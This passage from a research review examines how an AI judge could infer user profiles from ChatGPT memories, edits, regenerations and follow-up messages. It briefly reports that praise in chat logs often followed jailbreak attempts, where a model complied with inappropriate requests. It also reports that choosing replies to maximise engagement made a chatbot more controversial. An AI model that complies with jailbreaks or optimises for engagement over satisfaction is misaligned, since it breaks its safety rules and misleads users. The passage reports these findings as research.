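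"Psychological" also covers ordinary material, such as a note that the user had not known what a Gantt chart was. Desires appear in 73% of the psychological entries, or about 38% of all entries, but this category combines preferences with wishes, aspirations and goals. "Wants to change careers" and "prefers short answers" would both count, though a judge could use only the second to infer how the user wants responses written. The study does not count preferences about responses separately.

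The headline figure, that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what the user said, is based on a weaker measure than the phrase suggests. The measure is the share of a memory's words that also appear anywhere in the user's context, including earlier memories. For example, one participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Only one of the memory's three words is in the message, but if an earlier memory began "User likes", the overlap would be 100%. When memories are compared only with the message that triggered them, the average overlap falls to 47%.

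A second test is a better guide. GPT-4o rated how well the user's messages and earlier memories supported each entry. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported (including the Nirvana memory) and 4% as unsupported. Two researchers checked 50 of these ratings and mostly agreed with them. Some of the "unsupported" memories may well be correct. In one case, ChatGPT saved a user's name after a request for a cover letter, probably from an uploaded file that GPT-4o didn't have. Most of these memories are therefore faithful to the conversation, but a minority are guesses.

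### Why a true memory may not help a judge

One of the entries rated highest for support was that the user "has reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model". It is accurate and would help ChatGPT continue that project, but it would not help a judge predict which of two cover letters the same person would prefer. This is an example of *persona sparsity*, in which a profile is true but contains nothing relevant to the choice.

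Stored memories are prone to adding the same amount to a judge's scores for both responses, because companies design them to help an assistant continue earlier work. OpenAI wants memory to help ChatGPT carry useful context forward, follow preferences and constraints, and stay current. For example, it tests whether ChatGPT suggests vegetarian meals after a user says "I'm vegetarian". Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, in OpenAI's results, the rate of following preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. This helps the user, but a judge has to predict the difference between two responses. If both suggest vegetarian meals, remembering that the user is vegetarian doesn't help the judge do that.

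"Works as a nurse" has a similar weakness. Suppose a nurse asks about digoxin toxicity, a risk with a heart drug, and gets two explanations. Both are correct, equally long and written in clinical terms. One begins with how the drug affects heart cells, the other with the signs to look for in a patient. Her job would help a judge reject a leaflet written for patients, but here the judge has to decide between two hypotheses about her: that she wants the signs first ($A$) or the mechanism first ($B$). A piece of evidence $m$ changes the odds by

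$$\frac{P(A \mid m)}{P(B \mid m)} = \frac{P(m \mid A)}{P(m \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first fraction on the right determines how much a piece of evidence changes the odds. Nurses on a ward may want the signs first, while nurses revising for an exam may want the mechanism, so "works as a nurse" is about equally likely under both hypotheses. The fraction is therefore close to 1, and the odds hardly change. Suppose that last month the nurse also rejected an explanation of insulin that opened with the mechanism, and wrote "start with what I should check". If such a message is eight times as likely from someone who wants the signs first, it multiplies the odds by eight. An assistant could easily save her job as a memory but keep nothing about the insulin exchange beyond "is learning about insulin".

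An entry from the donated data shows how a stored memory can omit what a user rejected. A participant asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to "something more interesting", ruling out travel writer and photographer and anything related to virtual reality. The memory records only that the occupation is now creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, without either of the rejections. The new occupation is the right thing to keep for an assistant continuing the project, but the rejected options are at least as informative for a judge of the user's taste.

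The loss matters even when a memory records a preference. Suppose the applicant tells her assistant to shorten a warm, full-page letter, and the assistant saves "prefers short cover letters". The memory contains neither draft, so a judge can't check whether she disliked the warmth instead and can only accept the assistant's explanation.

Leaving an assistant's failed drafts out of its memory also makes sense, because the assistant might otherwise repeat its mistakes. The software developer Simon Willison had worried that ChatGPT's memory would carry bad context from one chat into the next. He found the risk smaller than expected because the 2025 version of its chat-history memory left out the model's responses. But a judge given the same material would see a request to "make it shorter" without the text that was too long.

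Stored memories can include a user's preferences as well as facts and projects. Anthropic lists communication preferences and working style among the things Claude remembers. With the prompt Anthropic provides for importing memories, which Willison also published, a user asks another assistant for "Preferences and corrections I've made to your behavior", in the user's own words where possible. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* describes a business version of Gemini that infers stylistic preferences from recent conversations. A judge should have these memories, and a rule like "never use bullet points" could settle some choices on its own. Most corrections are less general, so a judge would still need to know what the user was correcting.

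A remembered preference may also belong to someone other than the user. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude already knows who the user's manager is "and how she likes updates written". A judge should use this memory when the user asks for an update to the manager, since the user will probably choose the draft the manager would like. It should ignore the memory when the user asks for a recipe. If a memory doesn't record whose preference it describes, or for which task, a judge may apply it too broadly.

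Saving more memories wouldn't necessarily fix this. Dash and colleagues had open models imitate ChatGPT's memory-writing on about 13,600 messages. ChatGPT had saved nothing after most of these messages, although GPT-4o had found personal data in them. They measured how far each memory was from its closest match in the other set, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was about 0.46 from the imitated memories to ChatGPT's, but only 0.1 in the other direction, so ChatGPT had left out a lot that a model could have saved. Some of that was presumably trivial. The share of memories with psychological content rose only from 52% to between 55% and 59%, and the models were still learning to write the kind of memory ChatGPT writes.

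Retrieval is more promising because the old conversations still contain the rejected drafts and the user's replies to them. A judge could use memories as an index. For example, the memory "Is applying for logistics jobs" would lead it to the earlier cover letters, where it could see what the applicant cut. ChatGPT and Claude can already show users links to past chats that informed a response. But in both products, a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, which would leave the judge with no evidence to check the memory against.

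### Do companies use memories to score or train responses?

None of the three companies says in its memory documentation that it uses memories to predict which response a user would prefer, or to score responses on that basis.

Two of them, OpenAI and Google, reserve the right to use memories in training more generally. OpenAI may use chats and "remembered information" from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. Its original announcement of the feature, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, included a similar term. Google lists chat summaries and personalized insights among the data it collects to improve its services, including its generative models. It also says it may train on memories imported from other assistants. Anthropic's help page on Claude's memory covers storage, retention and export, but not training.

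OpenAI's account of how it evaluates memory comes closest to describing scoring. In one kind of test, a user asks what to buy for an underwater camera setup she described in an earlier chat, and the model is "rewarded" if it correctly uses what it remembers. The test checks whether the recommended flash trigger fits her camera, so a rambling answer could earn the reward even if she would only want to read a brief one. One of these companies could still be using a simulated judge internally, since a general permission to "improve models" is broad enough to cover it.

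## What do edits, regenerations and follow-up messages reveal?

Old conversations also record what the user did after each response. The applicant may have asked for a shorter letter, edited the draft herself, regenerated it, or left without replying. Such actions are *implicit signals*, which may show satisfaction or dissatisfaction even though she didn't intend them as ratings. They are far more common than ratings, but each has several possible causes, and a procedure that infers the wrong cause will build an inaccurate profile.

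### Follow-up messages

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback in follow-up messages into five types, and later researchers have adopted their scheme. One type is positive and four are negative:

- Praise, such as "Great, that works."
- Rephrasing, where the user puts the same request in other words in the hope of a better answer.
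- Pointing out a fault without correcting it, such as "That's wrong."
- Pointing out a fault and correcting it, such as "No, I worked there until 2023."
- Asking for clarification, where the user wants information that the response left out.

Corrections are the most useful of these signals for building a profile, because the user says what was wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted over 170,000 examples of such feedback from conversations with models, and found more of it in newer conversations than in older ones.

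Jin and colleagues sorted the WildChat messages mentioned earlier into broader categories. They seem to have counted only conversations with at least one follow-up, so the last column below omits the opening requests.

| Type of message | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.1% | |
| New request | 40.4% | 55% |
| Renewed attempt with feedback | 26.5% | 36% |
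| Same prompt again, nothing added | 4.8% | 7% |
| Praise | 1.25% | 2% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages are renewed attempts with feedback. Users who got what they wanted have mostly left by then, so long conversations disproportionately involve people who are still trying. The high share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that assistants get worse as a conversation goes on.

The measured amount of feedback also depends on what counts as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them, a much higher rate than in the table. One reason is that they count a message like "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first answer fell short. It may have, but the user may also have been pleased with the plot and thought of the label only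 on seeing it. In their study of Google's coding assistant, Nam and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty with a third label, "cannot judge", alongside satisfied and unsatisfied. They used it for users who move to an unrelated question or paste in an error message without comment. A similar label would make a judge's profile more reliable, since a forced guess about an ambiguous message can end up in the profile as a preference.

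Models are not very good at finding feedback. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each user message after the first in 109 conversations. It chose the correct label out of six (the five types of feedback and "no feedback") 49% of the time, compared with 22% for an earlier prompt. On the simpler question of whether a message contained any feedback, it found 36% of the messages that did, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. So for every 100 messages with feedback, someone building profiles this way would find 36 and wrongly flag about 23 others. These figures are rough, because the reported accuracy on the yes-or-no question is lower than on a three-way version of it, which is impossible if both come from the same predictions.

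Newer models would probably do better, but part of the difficulty comes from the messages themselves. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on the six labels was only 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Annotators can only guess whether a user was satisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used labels from the users themselves, who reported dissatisfaction in 17.8% of cases in English conversations. It scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages a detector's precision as it flags more messages. Random guessing would score 17.8% here and a perfect detector 100%. The best model scored about 33%, 15 points above random guessing, so users' messages do contain faint signs of dissatisfaction. Comparing a message with the same user's previous one seemed to help, perhaps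 because people differ so much in how bluntly they normally write.

Praise is rare and can be a misleading signal. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising the model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, a dataset collected from Chatbot Arena's website, many of the low-quality requests that led to praise were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, meaning to get it to break its safety rules. This observation comes from reading examples, and Liu and colleagues give no rate for it. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were of higher quality than average. Praise during a jailbreak attempt is partly a tactic to encourage the model to go further, so a profile that records it as "likes responses in this style" would be misleading.

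### Edits

When the applicant edits a draft of the letter, she produces the text she wanted. The record then contains both versions, and there is good reason to think she prefers the second. Unlike a paid annotator, she also has a stake in getting the letter right.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set up a learning problem around this, called PRELUDE. In each round $t$, the user presents a context $x_t$, such as an article to summarise. The assistant infers a preference $f_t$ from earlier edits, in words, and uses it to write a response $y_t$. The user edits this into $y_t'$, and the assistant incurs a cost:

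$$c_t = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y_t')$$

The edit distance is the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If each word is one token, changing "I would be truly delighted to attend" to "I would be glad to attend" takes one deletion and one replacement, so the distance is 2. The assistant's goal is to minimize the total distance over all rounds.

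Edit distance, counted in words, is a crude measure of how unhappy a user was with a response. Deleting a 60-word closing paragraph takes a second but adds 60 to the distance. Correcting the company's name in a job application may add only 1, even though the mistake could have lost the user the job.

Gao and colleagues' algorithm for this problem, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. Convert the new context into a vector and find the $k$ most similar past contexts, each stored with the preference inferred at the time.
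2. If $k$ is more than 1, have a language model merge these preferences into one, $f_t$.
3. Write the response with $f_t$ in the prompt, and let the user edit it.
4. If the cost is above a threshold $\delta$, ask the model for the preference that best explains the edit. If not, keep $f_t$.
5. Store the result with the context.

CIPHER uses $f_t$ to write responses, but a simulated judge could use it as a profile of the user. Retrieval in step 1 lets the profile vary with the task, so a preference for bullet points in notes isn't applied to a letter to a friend.

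Step 4 treats a response that the user left unedited as confirmation of the preference used to generate it. Gao and colleagues did this because a model asked to explain an empty edit would answer that the user has no preference. But a user may also leave a response alone because they are in a hurry. If the preference was wrong, CIPHER would then store it a second time and might retrieve both copies in the next round.

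Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 playing a user who had a different hidden preference for each source of documents, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages, or informal emails with no closing for personal problems. The assistant wasn't told the source. GPT-4 first checked whether a response satisfied the preference and edited it only if it didn't, because when asked to edit straight away, it always changed something. The table gives the total amount of editing over 200 rounds, with the best version of CIPHER for each task.

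| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference given to the assistant | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced the simulated user's editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. But when the assistant applied a single preference to every kind of document, the user had to edit summaries more than if the assistant had learned nothing. A judge that relies on a single-paragraph user profile runs the same risk.

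Fewer edits don't guarantee a more accurate profile. Gao and colleagues checked how often the inferred preference was closer in wording to the true preference for its source than to those for the other sources. The version with the fewest email edits passed this check in 36% of rounds, compared with 25% expected by chance. Another version passed in 49% but needed more editing, although the amount of editing varied a lot between runs for both. Humans had only a small part in the tests. Three people edited a set of 20 summaries, following the preference they had been given rather than their own.

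A further complication is that people often stop editing before the text is right. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of editor. A *strong* editor fixes everything she dislikes, while a *weak* editor has the same tastes but fixes only some of it each time. For example, a weak editor might shorten the text but tolerate its effusive tone.

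The difference matters because an edit supports two separate conclusions. The first is that the edited text is a good example of what the user wants. This holds for a strong editor but can fail badly for a weak one, whose final version may still contain most of what she dislikes. The second is that she prefers her version to the draft, which holds for both. To make the second conclusion precise, Misra and colleagues assume that

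$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the user edits $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi_\star$ is the ideal assistant for this user. If the ideal assistant is five times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, the user is five times as likely to edit $y$ into $y'$ as $y'$ into $y$. Bad edits can happen under this assumption, but they are less likely than the good edits that would reverse them.

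Misra and colleagues tested both conclusions on Gao and colleagues' tasks, with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, as the user, so this evidence is simulated too. An untrained assistant's summaries needed edits of about 0.94 tokens per token written. Training on strong editors' texts as good examples lowered this to 0.54, but training on weak editors' texts lowered it only to 0.93. Using the same weak edits as preference pairs lowered it to 0.83. With strong editors, however, preference pairs raised it to 1.08, worse than no training. For emails, pairs did better than good examples with both kinds of editor.

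A profile built from edits should therefore give more weight to what the user changed than to what she left unchanged. If the applicant shortens a letter but keeps its warm opening, the edit is decent evidence that she prefers shorter letters but poor evidence that she likes the warmth.

### Regenerations and silence

A regeneration contains no words and no corrected text. How much it reveals depends on how often the user regenerates responses that were fine. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 30% of an assistant's responses disappoint the user, and that she regenerates 40% of the disappointing ones and 10% of the satisfactory ones. With $D$ for disappointment and $R$ for a regeneration, Bayes' rule gives

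$$P(D \mid R) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.3}{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.12}{0.19} \approx 63\%$$

If she does nothing, the probability of disappointment falls, but not by much:

$$P(D \mid \text{no } R) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.18}{0.81} \approx 22\%$$

Out of 1,000 responses, she regenerates 190, of which 70 were fine and 120 disappointed her. She leaves the other 810 alone, but 180 of those disappointed her too. She therefore leaves more disappointing responses alone than she regenerates, and a system that counted every response she left alone as approved would be wrong about 180 of them.

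The result depends on the user's habits. If she likes having several versions to choose from and also regenerates 40% of satisfactory responses, a regeneration leaves the probability unchanged at 30%. A judge would need these rates for each user, and they are hard to estimate without asking her which responses disappointed her.

Regeneration rates are hard to find. The closest public measurement is probably Jin and colleagues' finding that 4.8% of user messages in WildChat repeat the same prompt with nothing added. Retyping a prompt takes more effort than pressing a regenerate button, so the two may not mean the same thing, and nobody asked these users why they did it. Some presumably disliked the answer, while others may have wanted more ideas or lost the first answer to a connection fault. A regeneration leaves a pair of responses to one request, but the pair has no preference label unless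 the user goes on to use one of them.

There is even less evidence about what copying reveals. When the applicant copies a letter out of the chat, she presumably plans to use it, which seems a good sign, but she may also plan to rewrite it in a word processor or ask another assistant to improve it. Two published lists of dissatisfaction signals, one from 2020 for voice assistants and one from 2026 for AI agents, include neither copying nor its absence.

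Both lists do include *abandonment*, where the user leaves before finishing. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) puts it beside interrupting the voice assistant and opening the next turn with "no" or "I said". The newer list, in *TRACE* (2026), a system that looks for dissatisfied users in the logs of AI agents, gives an abrupt end to a session the same full weight as a thumbs-down. Signals that a model has to infer from the user's language get a weight $w_s$ of 0.8 or 0.5, and the system takes the largest product of weight and confidence:

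$$c = \max_s\, w_s \cdot \text{conf}_s$$

It investigates a session if $c$ reaches 0.7 or if any full-weight signal is present. A signal with weight 0.5 therefore can't trigger an investigation on its own, however confident the model is, but abruptly closing the window can.

Such a high weight may suit an agent that was halfway through a database query, but it is much harder to defend for ordinary questions. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that only 17.6% of first replies in WildChat-4.8M led to another message (the share is higher in the earlier release). They point out that a user may stop because she has her answer. Counting every such stop as a failure would mean that the assistant failed more than four times out of five.

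Implicit feedback is easier to get from search engines than from chatbots. According to *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020), users of one commercial search engine clicked on the feedback links for fewer than 0.001% of the answers it displayed. But the logs also recorded when users clicked on sources, expanded answers and moved on to related queries. A chatbot's answer is often complete, so the user has nothing to click on. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) says that implicit feedback is harder to use in such systems because abandonment is more likely, and describes research on negative signals as relatively sparse.

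The messages just before a user goes silent help somewhat to explain the silence. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of messages to ChatGPT, found that expressions of frustration were among the strongest predictors that a user would stop engaging, and that thanks often came at the end of a successful exchange. Silence after "thats still wrong" is therefore quite different evidence from silence after "ok thank you!" Most silences follow neither kind of message, because the user wrote a single request and left.

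Response time can also affect whether a user continues, whatever the quality of the answer. Chen and colleagues used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models. Heavy traffic slowed some answers regardless of their content. Doubling the wait made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. Slower replies also made WildChat users less likely to continue. The effects are small, but they mean that some users don't follow up because the server was slow.

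Showing an answer all at once made it less likely to win votes, while slowness had no detectable effect as long as the answer appeared on the screen bit by bit. For part of 2026, compar:IA saved money on repeated prompts by randomly choosing whether to generate a new answer or replay a stored one from the same model. Replayed answers filled the screen in a fraction of a second. Among answers to the same prompt, a replay lowered the chance of winning a decisive vote (one that wasn't a tie) by 25.8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also found 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also more often called the instant versions superficial and incorrect. Even explicit votes are therefore influenced by things unrelated to the user's taste in responses. A simulated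 judge that reads only the text would have to give both versions the same score, even if it had the user's profile.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested whether long conversations are a sign of good responses, using BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta. They used 3.1 million messages that the bot had sent to the public to train classifiers that predicted whether the user would reply, or would reply with at least 5 or 20 words. For each new turn, they generated 20 candidate messages and chose the one with the highest predicted score.

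| Chosen for | Controversial | Unfriendly | Net win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 17% | 9% | |
| Any reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 |
| Reply of 5 or more words | 19% | 9.5% | +5 |
| Reply of 20 or more words | 17% | 12.5% | +12 |
| Joyful reply of 5 or more words | 8.5% | 6% | +9.5 |

The last column is the share of comparisons that the new message won minus the share it lost, as judged by crowdworkers. Choosing messages to get any reply at all produced clearly more controversial ones, possibly because people tend to answer when provoked. The 5-word target raised the share of controversial messages slightly. The 20-word target didn't raise it, but did make the chatbot less friendly. Crowdworkers also preferred the 20-word target's messages by the widest margin, so reply length does carry some information about quality. Whether the user replies seems to carry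 very little. Pang and colleagues note that other researchers had used the retry rate, a measure similar to regeneration, to make a chatbot more engaging. A similar objection applies there, since engagement isn't the same as satisfaction. All of this evidence comes from social chat, and a person with a job application to finish has less reason to stay and argue.

### A lasting taste, a need of the task, or an error

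Even when the applicant sends a message as clear as "Make it shorter," a judge still has to determine how far it applies to her next request.

| Reading | Prediction for her next letter | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting taste | She will choose the shorter draft | "From now on", or the same correction in unrelated tasks |
| Need of this task | No prediction, unless the same limit applies | "This time", or a limit set by someone else |
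| Plain error | No prediction about length | The draft repeated a paragraph, which anyone would cut |

The third reading, that an edit corrects a fact, is easy to overlook. If she changes the year in which she left a job, any other user with her history would have done the same. CIPHER has no separate category for such corrections. The PRELUDE framework assumes that a hidden preference drives all of the user's edits, so the model has to explain each sizeable edit as a matter of taste, even one that only fixes a wrong date. CIPHER handles the needs of a task better, because it stores each preference with its context and wouldn't apply a cover letter's half-page limit to a recipe. But it would probably still apply one employer's limit to her next cover letter.

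*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explicitly distinguishes one-off requests from lasting preferences. It works alongside a coding agent and turns the user's corrections into rules for later tasks. First, a model checks whether a message might contain a reusable correction. If so, a second step uses the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what she still accepts, and supports each point with an exact quotation from her message. A third step compares the result with the existing rules and adds a rule, revises one or does nothing. Each rule has a scope (such as this project or all tasks), conditions and exceptions. If the user already has a rule asking for concise answers, "Be detailed this time" doesn't change it, but "from now on, be more detailed" replaces it. If the system can't determine the scope of a correction, it creates no active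 rule.

Zhou and colleagues tested the first decision, whether to keep a correction, on 192 instructions. They took 24 behaviours that came up repeatedly in real correction logs and worded each in eight ways. The system rejected all 48 instructions that applied only to the current task and held back all 24 that were unclear about when they applied. It kept 113 of the 120 that were meant to last. It also got the scope and conditions right in 175 of the 192 cases.

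This is a strong result on a fairly easy version of the problem. The researchers worded each instruction to make clear whether it should last, but "Make it shorter" doesn't indicate this. Because TellOnce is cautious, it would probably store nothing from such a message, which avoids overgeneralising but loses a real preference if she has one. If she asks for the same thing in several unrelated tasks, that could show whether the preference is lasting. With five or six conversations per person, as in PRISM, she may never repeat the request.

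Keeping the right rule doesn't ensure that a model will apply it. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 19 coding tasks, with and without written rules drawn from one user's corrections. The models followed the relevant preferences 32% of the time with no rules, 55% with all the rules in the prompt, and 70% with a version that specified when each rule applied and how to check it. The models were doing the tasks, not judging the results, and the preferences came from only one person, but a judge with "wants concrete content" in its prompt may similarly overlook it.

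Most of Zhou and colleagues' other experiments used simulated users for the learning and test tasks, so they compared their simulation method with the behaviour of five AI researchers at 790 real moments from their work with agents. The researchers had corrected the agent in 357 of these. The simulated user predicted 95% of those corrections, and 86% of the corrections it made came where a researcher had also made one. But its feedback identified the underlying preference for only 67% of the researchers' corrections. Predicting that a person will object is not enough for a profile, which also needs to record what the objection is.

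## How accurate are inferred profiles?

A profile can be accurate in three senses. It is *supported* if the conversations contain good evidence for it, *true* if it fits the person, and *useful* if it helps a judge predict her choices. A statement can have one of these qualities without the others, as in these invented lines from the applicant's profile.

| Line in the profile | Supported? | True? | Useful for choosing a cover letter? |
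|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers brief writing", from one employer's half-page limit | No | Yes, by luck | Yes |
| "Is moving to Leeds", from a message in March | Yes | No, she turned the job down | No |
| "Is applying for logistics jobs" | Yes | Yes | Hardly, as both drafts are for such a job |

According to Choi and colleagues, most earlier work evaluated profiles mainly by their usefulness, which gives little assurance that they summarize the record faithfully. A careful reader needs only the transcript to check whether it supports a profile, but checking whether the profile is true is harder because it involves the person described.

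### Do the conversations support the profile?

Zhang and colleagues extracted 1,983 attributes from the histories of 77 users, 47 from WildChat and 10 from each of three synthetic datasets. Three annotators, recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific, saw each attribute beside the conversation history and the excerpt offered as evidence. They answered "Makes sense", "Maybe" or "Doesn't make sense".

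The share of attributes marked "Maybe" or "Doesn't make sense" was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. Much personalisation research relies on synthetic conversations, so its results are probably too optimistic. The real users were also fairly easy cases, because Zhang and colleagues had removed scripted accounts, people with little history, and people who mostly used the model for bulk processing or tried to break its safety rules.

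The annotators often disagreed with one another. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items that the annotators labeled the same way, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each had assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. In this study kappa was 0.314. Suppose, to simplify, that two annotators each accept 60% of attributes and doubt 40%. They would agree on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of attributes by chance, and a kappa of 0.314 would mean they agreed on about 67%. They would differ on about one attribute in three, so whether a conversation supports an attribute is partly a matter of opinion.

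The three annotators marked 1,225 attributes, or 62%, as uncertain or rejected. This count probably includes every attribute that at least one of them doubted, so it overstates how many a typical reader would reject. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 attributes by the most likely reason for the doubt.

| Reason | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53.9% | One translation request became "is learning French" |
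| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The excerpt didn't contain the details that the attribute relied on |
| Confusing the task with the person | 16.1% | A prompt for a fictional cover letter became "has five years of marketing experience" |
| Not a lasting trait | 6.0% | The attribute only described the current task |
| Other | 3.7% | |

The split is approximate, because GPT-5.4 had to guess what the annotators were thinking. Some of the evidence counted as missing may have been elsewhere in the history.

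An overgeneralised attribute distorts a judge's choices most when a new request resembles the one it was inferred from. If a profile lists "is learning French" because a user once asked for a translation, that won't affect the choice between two recipes. But the next time she asks for a translation, the judge might favour a response that includes a grammar lesson when she only wants to send an email.

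### Checking and revising attributes

To catch such errors, Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Given an attribute and its excerpt, the verifier predicts whether people would accept the attribute. The training penalised missed problems more heavily than false alarms. A missed problem goes straight into the profile, whereas a flagged attribute only goes back to the extraction model for revision.

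The trained verifier flagged 93% of the problematic attributes, and 59% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.4 flagged only 48% when it had the same instructions as the annotators. A prompt rewritten around the common errors raised this to 97%, but then fewer than half of its flags were correct. The published scores imply that about 35 in every 100 test attributes were problematic, which gives these approximate counts:

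| Verifier | Problems caught, out of 35 | Sound attributes flagged, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, annotators' instructions | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4, rewritten prompt | 34 | 40 |
| Trained RoBERTa | 33 | 23 |

In the trial on 250 attributes, acceptance rose from 58% to above 90% after revision. That is a large gain for little extra work, but some of it may come from making claims weaker. If "is learning French" became "has asked for a French translation", any annotator would accept it, but it would be less useful to a judge. The trial did not measure whether the revised attributes predicted more choices.

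Accuracy also depends on the source material. For *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), a model wrote profiles from the pages on which wiki editors describe themselves. One of the researchers checked 50 of these profiles and found that every one contained relevant information that the page supported. This test is lenient, since a profile could pass it and still contain an error. Even so, a self-description is much easier to summarise than a chat history of a hundred requests for help with other things.

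### What models add when they use a profile

A judge may also invent details about a user even when the profile it applies is sound. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested for this in *The Personalization Mirage* with 150 made-up users. Each user had 15 attributes, but the twelve models tested saw only three facts, for example that the user is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat. The models then did six tasks for each user, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's home.

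Claude Opus 4.7 classified every claim the responses made about the user. A claim counted as unsupported if it rested on a stereotype or on nothing, even if it matched one of the hidden attributes. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were unsupported. On a sample of 400 claims, Claude's labels agreed with a human annotator's with a kappa of 0.86, far above the 0.314 among Zhang and colleagues' annotators. This is presumably because three short facts leave much less to interpret than a history of conversations.

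The rate depended heavily on the task, from 27% for gifts to 58% for describing the home. When the models only had to list what they could infer and give their evidence, the same judge marked 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences as incorrect. The comparison isn't quite fair, because "incorrect" may be a looser standard than "unsupported", and describing a stranger's home requires making things up. But it suggests that a model can write a careful profile and then go well beyond it when it has to give an answer. A simulated judge is in a similar position, since it has to pick a draft even when the profile contains nothing relevant.

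Asking a model how much it made up is a poor way to choose between models. Of the twelve models, Qwen3-8B classed the smallest share of its own claims as unsupported (13%) and Claude the largest (49%). The correlation between the two measures was −0.60, but with so few models the uncertainty range just includes zero. Self-assessment was more informative within a single model. A confidence cut-off like the one in Zhang and colleagues' extraction procedure can therefore help to rank one model's attributes, but the same cut-off may mean something different for another model.

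### Is the profile true of the person?

Zhang and colleagues' annotators read other people's conversations, so their labels measure how well the conversations support an attribute, and only indirectly whether it is true. The annotators could see that one translation request is thin evidence for "is learning French", but the user may well have been learning French. They could also have accepted a plausible attribute that the user would have found absurd.

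Studies that ask users to rate inferences about themselves report fairly high accuracy. Monteiro and colleagues had 18 ChatGPT users rate 215 inferences drawn from their own histories. The users judged 77% accurate and were neutral about another 7%. Shaikh and colleagues found a similar rate, 76%, for the system that Monteiro and colleagues adapted. However, participants in the Monteiro study picked about half of the inferences because they stood out, and the software added the most sensitive of those they hadn't picked, so the sample wasn't random.

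The system made familiar kinds of errors. When one participant pasted in a job description, it treated a detail from the description as a fact about them. It attached someone else's name to another participant. It treated a third participant's single request as an ongoing habit, and she said she wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time."

Seki and Tahara (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, had 15 paying ChatGPT users in Japan ask GPT-5.2 for a profile of themselves. The profile covered 18 headings, from name to values, and separated facts the user had stated from the model's inferences. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants gave a 5 or 6 to 76% of the "facts" and 72% of the inferences. Nearly all the "facts" should have scored a 6 if users had really stated them, so the "fact" label was not very reliable.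 The model's confidence in an inference correlated only moderately with the user's rating (0.41).

GPT-5.2 often declined to infer where someone came from, but it inferred a personality and a set of values for all 15 participants. About 73% of these descriptions got a 5 or 6. These ratings may reflect the Barnum effect as much as the profiles' accuracy, because people readily accept vague and flattering descriptions of themselves, such as "Values clarity and careful thinking."

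A stricter test has people describe themselves before they see the profile. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 employees of one organisation. Each person rated 92 statements about how they communicate, such as "I like to talk a lot", from 1 to 5. A model rated the same statements for each person, using 90 days of meeting transcripts and work chats instead of conversations with an assistant.

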